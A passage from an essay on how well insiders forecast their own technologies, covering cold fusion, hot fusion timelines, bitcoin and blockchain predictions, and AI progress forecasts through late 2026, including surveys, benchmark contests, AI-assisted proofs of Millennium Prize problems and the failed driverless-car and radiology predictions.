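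Funding for cold fusion, and belief in it, lasted longer in Utah. The state legislature appropriated $5 million in 1989, most of which went to a new National Cold Fusion Institute. Deseret News' *Brophy optimistic that fusion institute will lure investors* (1989) reported that James Brophy, the university's vice president for research, told legislators in October he was confident that 10 to 20 companies or private participants would invest by the end of the fiscal year. He said this a few weeks before the panel's final report.

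The state's auditor later reported in the Utah Legislature's *Fusion/Energy Council* (1993) that the institute had spent $4,385,823 on research, of which private contributors supplied $90,516, about 2%. Legal fees to nine firms came to another $1,012,103. Brophy, a promoter, had made a forecast about other people's money, and it was badly wrong.

Two weeks before the institute closed at the end of June 1991, its director, Fritz Will, said he was absolutely convinced that some form of fusion was taking place there. But Deseret News' *U. official defends funding fusion* notes that the latest experiments had produced no heat. The makers in Utah were as sure as the sponsors, and the doubt came from outside, so Utah doesn't fit MacKenzie's certainty trough.

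### The literature after 1989

Cold fusion papers kept appearing after most scientists had lost interest. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 246 publications in 1989, 320 in 1990 and 177 in 1991. The number fell to 96 in 1992, 54 in 1995 and 20 in 2001. More than half of the 1,309 publications came out in the first three years.

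The number of papers peaked in the year after the panel's verdict, partly because papers take months to write and publish. The count measures activity rather than belief, since a paper reporting a failed replication counts as much as one claiming success. Of the papers in the journals Ackermann analysed by subject, 40% were in nuclear science and technology and only 6% were in electrochemistry, the discoverers' own field.

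Another sign of trouble was the pattern of collaboration. In most fields, co-author links grow faster than the number of authors, because researchers gradually settle on shared questions and methods. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, describe this with the formula *E* = *cN*<sup>α</sup>, where *E* is the number of links, *N* the number of authors and *c* a constant for each field. For nanotechnology α is 1.36, so doubling the number of authors multiplies the links by about 2.6. Among the fields they had studied, only cold fusion had an α consistent with 1, which means that links only doubled when authors did. However, the measure is a poor early warning, because research on H5N1 bird flu, a real subject, had an α of only 1.05.

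### What later experiments measured

The researchers who carried on usually blamed the failures on too little deuterium in the palladium. In 2004, at their request, the US Department of Energy asked 18 scientists to re-examine the evidence. The department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) shows that the reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. They were much more sceptical about the cause. Two-thirds of those who commented found the evidence for nuclear reactions inconclusive, one found it convincing, and the rest were somewhat convinced.

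The supporters' document reported helium in five of sixteen cells that were supposedly producing heat, usually at levels barely above background. Some reviewers suspected contamination from the air, which had misled Paneth and Peters. Most reviewers said the effects weren't repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade of work. None wanted a dedicated federal programme, but nearly all thought agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals.

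Google funded the most thorough modern search for cold fusion, at a cost of about $10 million according to Pocketmags' *Google funds cold fusion research*. From 2015, about 30 scientists at several institutions looked for the effect. In *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, published in Nature, Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) reported that they had found no evidence of it. They still thought scientists might have dismissed the subject too early, because the conditions that supporters consider necessary are so hard to create and maintain. That is a reasonable argument for studying palladium, but supporters can make the same argument after any negative result.

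Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist in that group, then led a different experiment at the University of British Columbia, where another team had failed to find excess heat in 1989. The apparatus fires deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target while an electrochemical cell loads more deuterium from the other. The university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) reports that one volt loaded as much deuterium into the palladium as 800 atmospheres of pressure would. The team detected neutrons, which are direct evidence of fusion, and the extra deuterium raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%.

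This result, also published in Nature, does not support the 1989 claim. The fusion came from accelerated ions hitting a solid target, a method physicists first demonstrated in 1934, and the team didn't measure heat. Nature Asia (2025) gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. Berlinguette's *The Thunderbird Reactor* describes the apparatus as a research tool and "not an energy-generating device".

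Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, ran a related experiment at much lower energies, firing slow deuterium ions into palladium and titanium. At the lowest energies they measured more than 10<sup>18</sup> times as much fusion as theory predicts for bare nuclei, and the standard corrections for surrounding electrons couldn't explain the excess. So physicists still have something to learn about fusion inside metals. But even the slowest ions had thousands of times the energy of an atom at room temperature, and the team detected no fusion when they switched off the beam and left the electrochemical cell running. The argument from missing neutrons also still holds, because it depends on what fusion produces, not on its predicted rate.

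### Hot fusion and its moving dates

Nobody doubts that hot fusion is possible, since it powers the sun and hydrogen bombs. In December 2022, scientists at Livermore announced that a laser experiment had released about 3 megajoules of fusion energy after delivering 2 megajoules to the fuel. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules to deliver those 2 (EnergyNow, 2023), so the facility was still far from producing useful power.

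Forecasters have been much less reliable about when a fusion reactor would be ready. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls from 60 years in the field that the promised wait grew from 10 years to 20 and then to 30, matching the age of the research programmes each time. This is one insider's wry memory, but researchers have also tried to check the pattern against published forecasts.

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 and fitted a curve to the waiting times they gave. The figures below match the curve for a first demonstration plant, one that sends fusion power to the grid. Adding each wait to its year gives the predicted date.

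| Year of forecast | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Takeda and his co-authors conclude that the old joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong, because the predicted wait is now shrinking. But if forecasters had the right date and kept to it, the wait would shrink by ten years every decade. Between 1992 and 2012 it grew by more than eight years, so the implied date slipped by almost three decades. The date held steady only between 2012 and 2022.

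The numbers are less precise than their decimal places imply. The review is the closest available to a systematic one, but its authors say they could not design a systematic search. They counted quoted jokes as forecasts, recording a writer's remark that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as a prediction of 50 years. About a dozen entries are of this kind, though most concern commercial plants rather than the demonstration plants in the table. Straight-line trends through the data were not statistically significant, and the collection leaves out all predictions from before 1985, the period when Turchi remembers the shortest promised timelines.

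The recent optimism may also have more than one cause. Fusion research has made progress, but private companies have joined the field, and some of the newest forecasts are the companies' own targets. They need investors, so they have a reason to name early dates. Takeda is himself chief strategist of a Japanese fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away*. At the other extreme, Griffiths, Pearson and colleagues complain in *The commercialisation of fusion for the energy market* that the International Energy Agency's main forecast leaves fusion out.

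### A false discovery and an inflated forecast

Unlike hot fusion researchers, who were right that fusion was possible but wrong about the timing, Fleischmann and Pons were wrong about whether their technology was possible. Expecting a usable technology would have been sensible if a jar on a bench really had produced 10 watts from a cubic centimetre of metal for days. Their mistake was experimental, so it is almost no evidence of whether they would have exaggerated the prospects of a device that worked.

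Cold fusion shows that distinguished builders can sincerely believe in an effect that isn't there, and that sponsors can keep believing in it after outsiders have tested it. This is a good reason for caution when a claim rests on a few laboratories' measurements that other laboratories can't repeat. The affair also shows how quickly independent tests can expose such a mistake when the experiment is cheap. By contrast, forecasters in 1992 could not have run any experiment to learn that fusion power would not arrive by 2011.

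When many unconnected people already use a technology, the basic question of whether it works is settled. Its builders may still be badly wrong about when it will improve, how widely it will spread and how much it will matter, as forecasters were with fission power. Adding cold fusion to a list of such failures would not make the list better evidence about those questions.

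## Cryptocurrency and blockchain

Bitcoin was the first cryptocurrency, and unlike Fleischmann and Pons's device, it works. It has run almost without interruption since January 2009, when someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released the software. People have argued about what it is good for, and its supporters have made three separate promises: that people would spend bitcoin as everyday money, that it would gain value as an investment, and that blockchain, the record-keeping method underneath it, would become a new base for trade, official records and government. Supporters often cite bitcoin's price as if it proved all three.

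### A ledger without a keeper

A bank stops its customers from spending the same money twice by keeping the ledger itself. Bitcoin has no bank, so a holder pays someone by signing the payment with a secret key and broadcasting it to a network of computers, many of which keep a full copy of the ledger. Computers called miners gather new payments into a block and compete to add it to the chain of earlier blocks. They try one number after another until a miner finds one that, combined with the block's contents, passes a very demanding test. A miner succeeds about every ten minutes and collects fees and newly created bitcoins. Each block also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who changed an old payment would have to redo the work for that block and every later one.

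The computers accept whichever valid chain took the most work. Suppose a cheat has a share *q* of the computing power and honest miners have the rest, *p*. If *q* is smaller than *p*, the cheat's chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)<sup>*z*</sup>. A cheat with a tenth of the power who is six blocks behind has about a one in 530,000 chance. A cheat with more than half the power will eventually catch up.

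This security takes a lot of electricity. Researchers at Cambridge estimated in 2025 that bitcoin used about 138 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity use. The main ledger can also record only about seven payments a second, so one payment for each of eight billion people would take about 36 years.

Other designs use less electricity. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99%. A group of companies can run a private blockchain with no mining at all, because the members know one another's identities. But such companies can often use an ordinary shared database instead.

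### Bitcoin as everyday money

Nakamoto described bitcoin as electronic cash in a 2008 paper, and in 2010 was sure that in 20 years there would "either be very large transaction volume or no volume". So far neither has happened, and bitcoin has had roughly half a million transactions a day in recent years. Jack Dorsey, who ran both Twitter and the payments company Square, said in 2018 that the world would end up with a single currency, probably within about ten years, and that he believed it would be bitcoin. That period ends around 2028, but in the Federal Reserve's survey for 2024 only about 2% of American adults had used any cryptocurrency to make a payment.

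The best test of bitcoin as everyday money was in El Salvador, where the government made it legal tender in September 2021 and offered $30 worth to citizens who downloaded an official app. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households and reported in 2023 that most people who downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the bonus. In 2025 the legislature dropped the rule that businesses must accept bitcoin, as part of a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund.

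At least one builder saw the trouble with payments early. Bitcoin Institute's *Mike Hearn declares 'Bitcoin has failed' and sells all his coins* (2016) reports that Hearn, a developer who had corresponded with Nakamoto, declared in a post on 14 January 2016 that "Bitcoin has failed" and said he had sold all his coins, then trading at about $400. In a passage quoted in Macdrifter's *The Resolution of the Bitcoin Experiment* (2016), he complained of backlogs, high and fast-rising fees, and a new feature that let buyers take back a payment after leaving the shop. He blamed people more than code, as five developers controlled changes to the main software and nobody had a procedure for removing one of them. LWN's *Hearn*, a short notice about the post, concluded that if bitcoin was failing, the cause was governance.

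Hearn was largely right about payments. In December 2017 the average fee briefly passed $50, and the games shop Steam stopped accepting bitcoin because of its fees and unstable price. But in *The Resolution of the Bitcoin Experiment* (2016), he also wrote that the network was "on the brink of technical collapse" and that the price's long-term trend "should probably be downwards". The network kept running, and even after the crash of December 2026 the price was more than a hundred times higher than when he sold. Hearn wasn't neutral, because he had given up on bitcoin and was by then working on a related technology at R3, a company building ledger software for banks.

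### Price targets

Tim Draper, an American venture capitalist, bought almost 30,000 bitcoins at a government auction in 2014. That September, with the price below $500, he predicted that bitcoin would reach $10,000 within three years. It did so in November 2017, about two months late. In April 2018 he predicted $250,000 by the end of 2022, which turned out to be fifteen times too high. Draper had much the same stake in the accurate prediction as in the inaccurate one, as did John Doerr with the internet and the Segway.

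Bitcoin has never come close to $250,000. Its record is a little above $126,000, reached in October 2025, according to IANS's *Bitcoin plummets below $60,000 for first time since October 2024* (2026). That same month Michael Saylor, chairman of Strategy, a company that raises money from investors to buy bitcoin, said he expected about $150,000 by the end of the year. Daodu's *Bernstein Says $125,000 by December* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the research and brokerage firm Bernstein expected bitcoin to rise 45% to $125,000 by December. On 5 December bitcoin was trading at around $43,000, according to International Business Times' *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026), so it would have to almost triple in under four weeks to reach Bernstein's forecast.

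| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Draper, 2014 | $10,000 within three years | Reached two months late |
| Hearn, 2016 | Long-term trend probably down from about $400 | About $43,000 in December 2026 |
| Kenneth Rogoff, 2018 | By 2028, $100 far more likely than $100,000 | Passed $100,000 in December 2024 |
| Draper, 2018 | $250,000 by the end of 2022 | About $16,500 |
| Saylor, 2025 | About $150,000 by the end of 2025 | About $87,500 |
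| Bernstein, 2026 | $125,000 by December 2026 | About $43,000 on 5 December |

Rogoff, a Harvard economist, was an outsider. In 2025 he admitted his mistake, saying he had expected stricter regulation and underestimated demand from the underground economy. In these six forecasts, both optimists and pessimists missed by large factors. The forecasts are not a fair sample, since people remember extreme ones, and they all concern the same price.

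The crash had little to do with whether anyone was using bitcoin. Bitcoin depends on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, and on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption, citing discoveries by AI companies. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that OpenAI and Anthropic then said the weaknesses their models had found "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

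The industry's leaders disagreed about the danger. Daily Baltic's *Bitcoin plunge sends global crypto market below $2 trillion* (2026) quotes Richard Teng, co-chief executive of the exchange Binance, as saying the fears were exaggerated. Brian Armstrong, who runs the rival exchange Coinbase, declared a "code red" to speed up his company's work on new encryption.

The bank Standard Chartered halved its 2027 bitcoin forecast to $100,000, still more than twice the current price. It did so because bitcoin's decentralised governance could slow the upgrade, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Hearn had complained about governance ten years earlier. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, reports that Bernstein's analyst also stayed optimistic, trusting the skill of bitcoin's cryptographers.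 Other supporters treat the hype cycle, or the four-year price cycle discussed in Belov's *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* (2026), as assurance of a recovery.

### Why a holder's forecast is also an advertisement

Bitcoin pays no dividends or interest, so a holder profits only if someone later pays more for it. A forecast of a higher price can help bring about that price, at least for a while, because it may persuade people to buy, and their buying pushes the price up. By contrast, Glenn Seaborg's forecasts for nuclear power may have encouraged utilities to order reactors, but they couldn't make a reactor generate more electricity. If Draper still held his 30,000 coins, every $1,000 rise in the price would make him $30 million richer. Strategy also gains when the price rises, and investors who expect a rise are more willing to buy the shares it sells to fund its next bitcoin purchase.

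Holders can still be honest. Draper risked about $18 million of his own money on bitcoin, which is better evidence of what he believed than anything he said afterwards. But the purchase shows only that he thought bitcoin was a good bet, which he could have thought even if he considered it unlikely to pay off.

In January 2009, Hal Finney, the first person to receive a bitcoin payment, proposed an "amusing thought experiment". He supposed that bitcoin became the world's dominant payment system and that its total value equalled all the world's household wealth. Each coin would then be worth about $10 million. Coins cost almost nothing to make at the time, so he asked whether the odds against this outcome were really a hundred million to one.

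For the same reason, a high price doesn't settle whether bitcoin will define an era. Suppose a coin would be worth $10 million if Finney's scenario came true and nothing otherwise. A buyer who gave the scenario a 1% chance could reasonably pay $100,000, ignoring risk and the long wait. Bitcoin could therefore trade at $100,000 while its buyers were 99% sure that it would never become the world's money. They might also want it for other reasons, such as saving, speculation or evading the law. Gold has been expensive for thousands of years, though hardly anyone uses it for everyday purchases. A crash is equally poor evidence that bitcoin won't define an era, because the price can halve in a month without any change in how people use the technology.

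### Ten per cent of world output

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when they expected each of 21 changes to happen. The survey received 816 responses, and the Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports that 57.9% of respondents expected blockchains to store 10% of world GDP by 2025.

The question is vague because GDP is a yearly flow of output, while a blockchain records a stock of assets. The most generous reading compares the value of all cryptocurrencies with one year's world output. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) puts that value at $1.718 trillion on 5 December 2026, nearly $2.7 trillion below its high in the autumn of 2025. The high was therefore about $4.4 trillion, or 3.8% of 2025 world output, which was about $117 trillion. The ratio was at that level only briefly, and by December 2026 it had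 fallen to about 1.4%.

The forecast missed by a factor of less than three, which is not a terrible result. When the respondents answered, all cryptocurrencies together were worth about $4 billion, or 0.005% of world output, so the share grew roughly 700-fold in ten years, though nearly all of that growth came from rising coin prices. If the question was about recording ordinary wealth, the forecast failed almost completely, because by late 2025 companies had put only roughly $30 billion of loans, government bonds and similar assets on public blockchains, about 0.03% of a year's world output.

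The respondents were also less sure about blockchain than about anything else on the list except an AI machine on a company's board of directors. By contrast, 78.2% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of the cars on American roads by 2025, a far worse miss. The survey's average date for blockchain to reach its 10% mark was 2027, which leaves out everyone who answered "never". For blockchain to reach the mark by then, the total value of cryptocurrencies would have to rise about sevenfold in a year.

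Another forecast in the survey came true only nominally. Of the respondents, 73.1% expected some government to collect tax through a blockchain by 2025. Ohio let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin from November 2018, but a payment company converted the coins so that the state received dollars. Fewer than ten businesses used the service before Ohio closed it in 2019.

Consultancies used the survey in their marketing. Deloitte's *Blockchain*, a page promoting the firm's services to potential clients, correctly reported that a majority of experts expected the 10% mark by 2025, and it called 2017 "the realm of the Blockchain". But most of those experts worked in information technology generally, and a client could easily have mistaken their guesses for specialist knowledge.

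### What the business projects delivered

In 2017 Gartner forecast that blockchain would add about $176 billion of business value by 2025 and more than $3.1 trillion by 2030, which would require growth of nearly 80% a year between those dates. Nobody can properly score the 2025 forecast, because companies don't report "business value added by blockchain". Spending on blockchain is easier to count, and the World Economic Forum's *Building Value with Blockchain* (2019) repeated a forecast that it would rise from $2.9 billion in 2019 to $12.4 billion in 2022. But spending doesn't measure value, since a failed $5 million pilot adds as much to the total as a successful one that cost the same.

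Surveys of companies had a similar weakness. In Deloitte (2018), 39% of respondents called blockchain overhyped. In the United States the share was 44%, up from 34% two years earlier, which Deloitte interpreted as a sign that more pragmatic people were taking an interest. The next year, Deloitte (2019) found that 53% considered the technology a critical priority. Some of this interest came from fear of falling behind. In another survey, which the World Economic Forum quotes, 57% of those investing in blockchain agreed that their organisation should adopt it to stay competitive. Companies could have been reacting to each other's plans without any of them having seen results.

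IBM and the shipping line Maersk launched TradeLens, one of the best-known blockchain projects, in 2018 to replace the paperwork that accompanies a container from port to port. Ports, customs offices and several rival lines joined. In November 2022 the two companies announced that they would close it, and it went offline early the next year. Maersk said the platform worked but the industry had not cooperated fully enough to make it commercially viable. Competitors had to trust a platform that Maersk partly controlled, even though a shared ledger is supposed to help parties who don't trust one another.

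The Australian stock exchange chose blockchain-style software in 2017 to replace the system that records who owns which shares. It had planned to switch over by early 2021. After repeated delays and a critical outside review, it stopped work in November 2022 and wrote off about 250 million Australian dollars. A year later it chose a more conventional system. The exchange had also bought a stake in Digital Asset, the company that supplied the software.

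Smaller projects left even less evidence. In 2018 John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, who worked in international development, looked up 43 uses of blockchain. They found plenty of press releases, some claiming cost savings of up to 90%, but no documentation of results. They then contacted the companies, and none would share data. Many of the pilots were young, so missing results meant less in 2018 than they would now. Some later systems have lasted. The financial technology firm Broadridge successfully runs a private ledger for repos, which are short-term loans backed by bonds. Few people outside finance will ever notice the ledger, but it handles more than $1 trillion of repos a month.

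### Unstable money and the case for stablecoins

The case for cryptocurrency is strongest in countries where the national currency is unreliable. Prices in Argentina rose by 211% in 2023, so peso savings held in cash lost about two-thirds of their purchasing power. The government also limited how many dollars people could buy. Critics with a stable currency and a reliable bank can easily overlook the value of money that people can hold on a phone and send abroad without permission.

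Bitcoin is a risky answer to that problem. In December 2023, Argentina's worst month, prices rose by about 25%, so pesos lost a fifth of their purchasing power. Bitcoin lost about half its value between 4 November and 5 December 2026. Many people in such countries therefore choose stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them for a fixed amount of ordinary money, nearly always one US dollar. The total value of stablecoins passed $300 billion in October 2025. Much of their use is still for trading other cryptocurrencies, but people also use them to hold savings, pay wages and send money home from abroad.

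Governments have begun to treat stablecoins as a permanent part of finance. A US law enacted in July 2025 will require issuers to back every token with cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets. It is due to take effect by January 2027. The European Union's rules have applied in full since December 2024, and companies already in business had until July 2026 at the latest to obtain a licence.

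Stablecoins fulfil part of cryptocurrency's original promise by letting people make payments without a bank account. They are also a new way of holding dollars, and have turned out to be the most useful cryptocurrency for people trying to escape a failing currency. But a stablecoin depends on a company that holds the reserves and can freeze a customer's tokens, and its value depends on the US central bank. Nakamoto had set out to make both kinds of institution unnecessary.

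## Artificial intelligence since 2015: forecasts that were too low and too high

Since about 2015, forecasters have often underestimated artificial intelligence, and so have the people who build it. This makes recent AI the main counterexample to the idea that insiders overrate their own technology. It is also better documented than nuclear power or early AI, because researchers collected thousands of dated forecasts before anyone knew the results. Some insiders did promise too much in these years, mostly about jobs and driverless cars.

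Engineers wrote the rules for the expert systems of the 1980s by hand. Engineers today train neural networks, programs that adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until their output fits a set of examples. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns this way from huge amounts of text.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers she contacted replied, and that they expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years.

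In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the researchers' forecasts in 2023 and counted six milestones that had come earlier than the median forecast and six that were late. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had been almost sure it would do by then.

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | First achieved |
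|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
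| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The last two results came after Alexander's article. In November 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student scored 90. The first survey's forecast for publishable theorems was forty years too late.

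The milestones were evenly split between early and late, but the early ones tended to involve different skills from the late ones. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI learned to use language and write programs sooner than researchers expected in 2016, but progressed more slowly than they expected in games and robotics.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. Scoring it in 2023, Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than forecast and none later, but none could have been late yet, because every median date was 2024 or later. ChatGPT is better evidence that the forecasts were too slow. It came out about three months after the survey ended and met five milestones that the researchers surveyed had expected to take between four and ten years. They also expected poker programs to take until 2027 to do something one had done in 2019, so many of them hadn't kept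 up with parts of their own field.

Alexander suspects that researchers tend to name a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Their predicted dates would have moved six years between the two surveys if they always named the same wait, and not at all if they had fixed dates in mind. The median shift was three years. On this view, the researchers of 2016 did well partly because their usual answer for a fairly hard problem happened to be right that year.

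Researchers' dates for human-level AI depended heavily on wording. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, it was 2138. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey from late 2019, gives 2060 for machines that can do nearly everything people can. Among the few people who answered both surveys, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though in such a small group the change could be due to chance. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023, the date had become earlier, 2047, and almost all of that change came after ChatGPT's release.

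### The benchmark contests

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, allow stricter scoring of forecasts than milestones do. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict the best scores a year ahead on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. The best model could then solve about 7% of MATH. Contestants expected 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the best model reached 68%.

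According to Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the contestants had, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a larger tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on the AI results that then occurred.

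| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The specialists and the superforecasters were both too pessimistic, the superforecasters more so. The four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them. If they had been independent, the specialists' figures would imply a chance of about one in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about one in 32,000.

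The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also less accurate on the cost of green hydrogen. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

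Both groups also underestimated how much companies would spend. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI had finished training its model GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the training had cost more than $100 million.

### The Metaculus tournament

Evidence of bias is weaker in forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. If forecasters are unbiased and honest about their uncertainty, the true answer should fall in each tenth of their probability distribution about a tenth of the time. The pooled results were consistent with that.

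The forecasts were consistent partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

This suggests that AI improves faster but has less effect than people expect. Prieto is wary of that reading because some of the measures had little to do with AI. One ranked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and another counted new papers over about six months, which depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had much time to affect the results. The forecasts weren't very good in either direction, and about 30% did no better than spreading probability evenly over the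 range of possible answers.

### Two famous problems in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems, and by the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of the other six, or help substantially in solving one. They put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025).

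The more hopeful panellists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Another panellist instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, put the chance at 40% by 2030, twice the typical figure, mainly because of what Hassabis had said. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland describes having to judge whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not".

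On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, so that a smooth flow becomes infinitely fast at some point, and the proof shows that they can. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Hassabis was wrong about his own company, since a rival solved the problem first, but his forecast of a year and a half was only about two months too short.

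The people who built the system at OpenAI had been less hopeful than Hassabis. They set it to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, but The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, one of the builders, as saying "We didn't expect it to solve any". They underestimated their own system only days before it succeeded.

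Ordinary users could not have repeated this result. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of several million dollars. They relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. Another model then rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

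On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it by working with Claude, the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians checked it the next day with several programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In this case a specialist worked alongside the model, whereas OpenAI's agents had run on their own once the company started them.

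*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, that a week before the proof, forecasters did not expect one until 2035. Yudkowsky adds that over three decades people had named this problem in advance as the sign to watch for. That makes the proof better evidence than the Navier–Stokes result, which was the one success out of six attempts.

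The panel's low forecast for 2027 may still turn out to be correct. Mayland, who gave AI almost no chance by 2027, points out that the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after publication and a further wait of at least two years, so neither proof can count before late 2028. Forecasts like his will probably score well because the question depends on the institute's procedures, even though AI did the mathematics in 2026.

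### "Stop training radiologists"

The best-known failed forecast of this period came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI and who then worked part-time at Google. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

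Five years after Hinton's forecast, radiologists were still reading nearly all scans. In 2025 American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The ten-year period in his forecast ended in November 2026.

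Hinton's forecast has been much more accurate about image analysis than about jobs. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, whose first results appeared in 2023, using AI to help sort breast scans cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, and they found at least as many cancers as without it. But one study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Even if every kind of scan allowed the same saving, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's day, and doctors keep ordering more scans. Hinton knew as much as anyone about neural networks, but he was an outsider to hospitals. Expert systems for diagnosis had run into much the same limit in the 1980s.

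### Driverless cars

The experts whom the World Economic Forum questioned in 2015 were far too hopeful about driverless cars, and so were the companies building them.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars carrying passengers in large numbers in 2021 | None in 2021; Ford shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none by 2021 |
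| Waymo, Google's sister company, 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars of one new model within two years of starting production | About 2,500 cars of all kinds in November 2025 |
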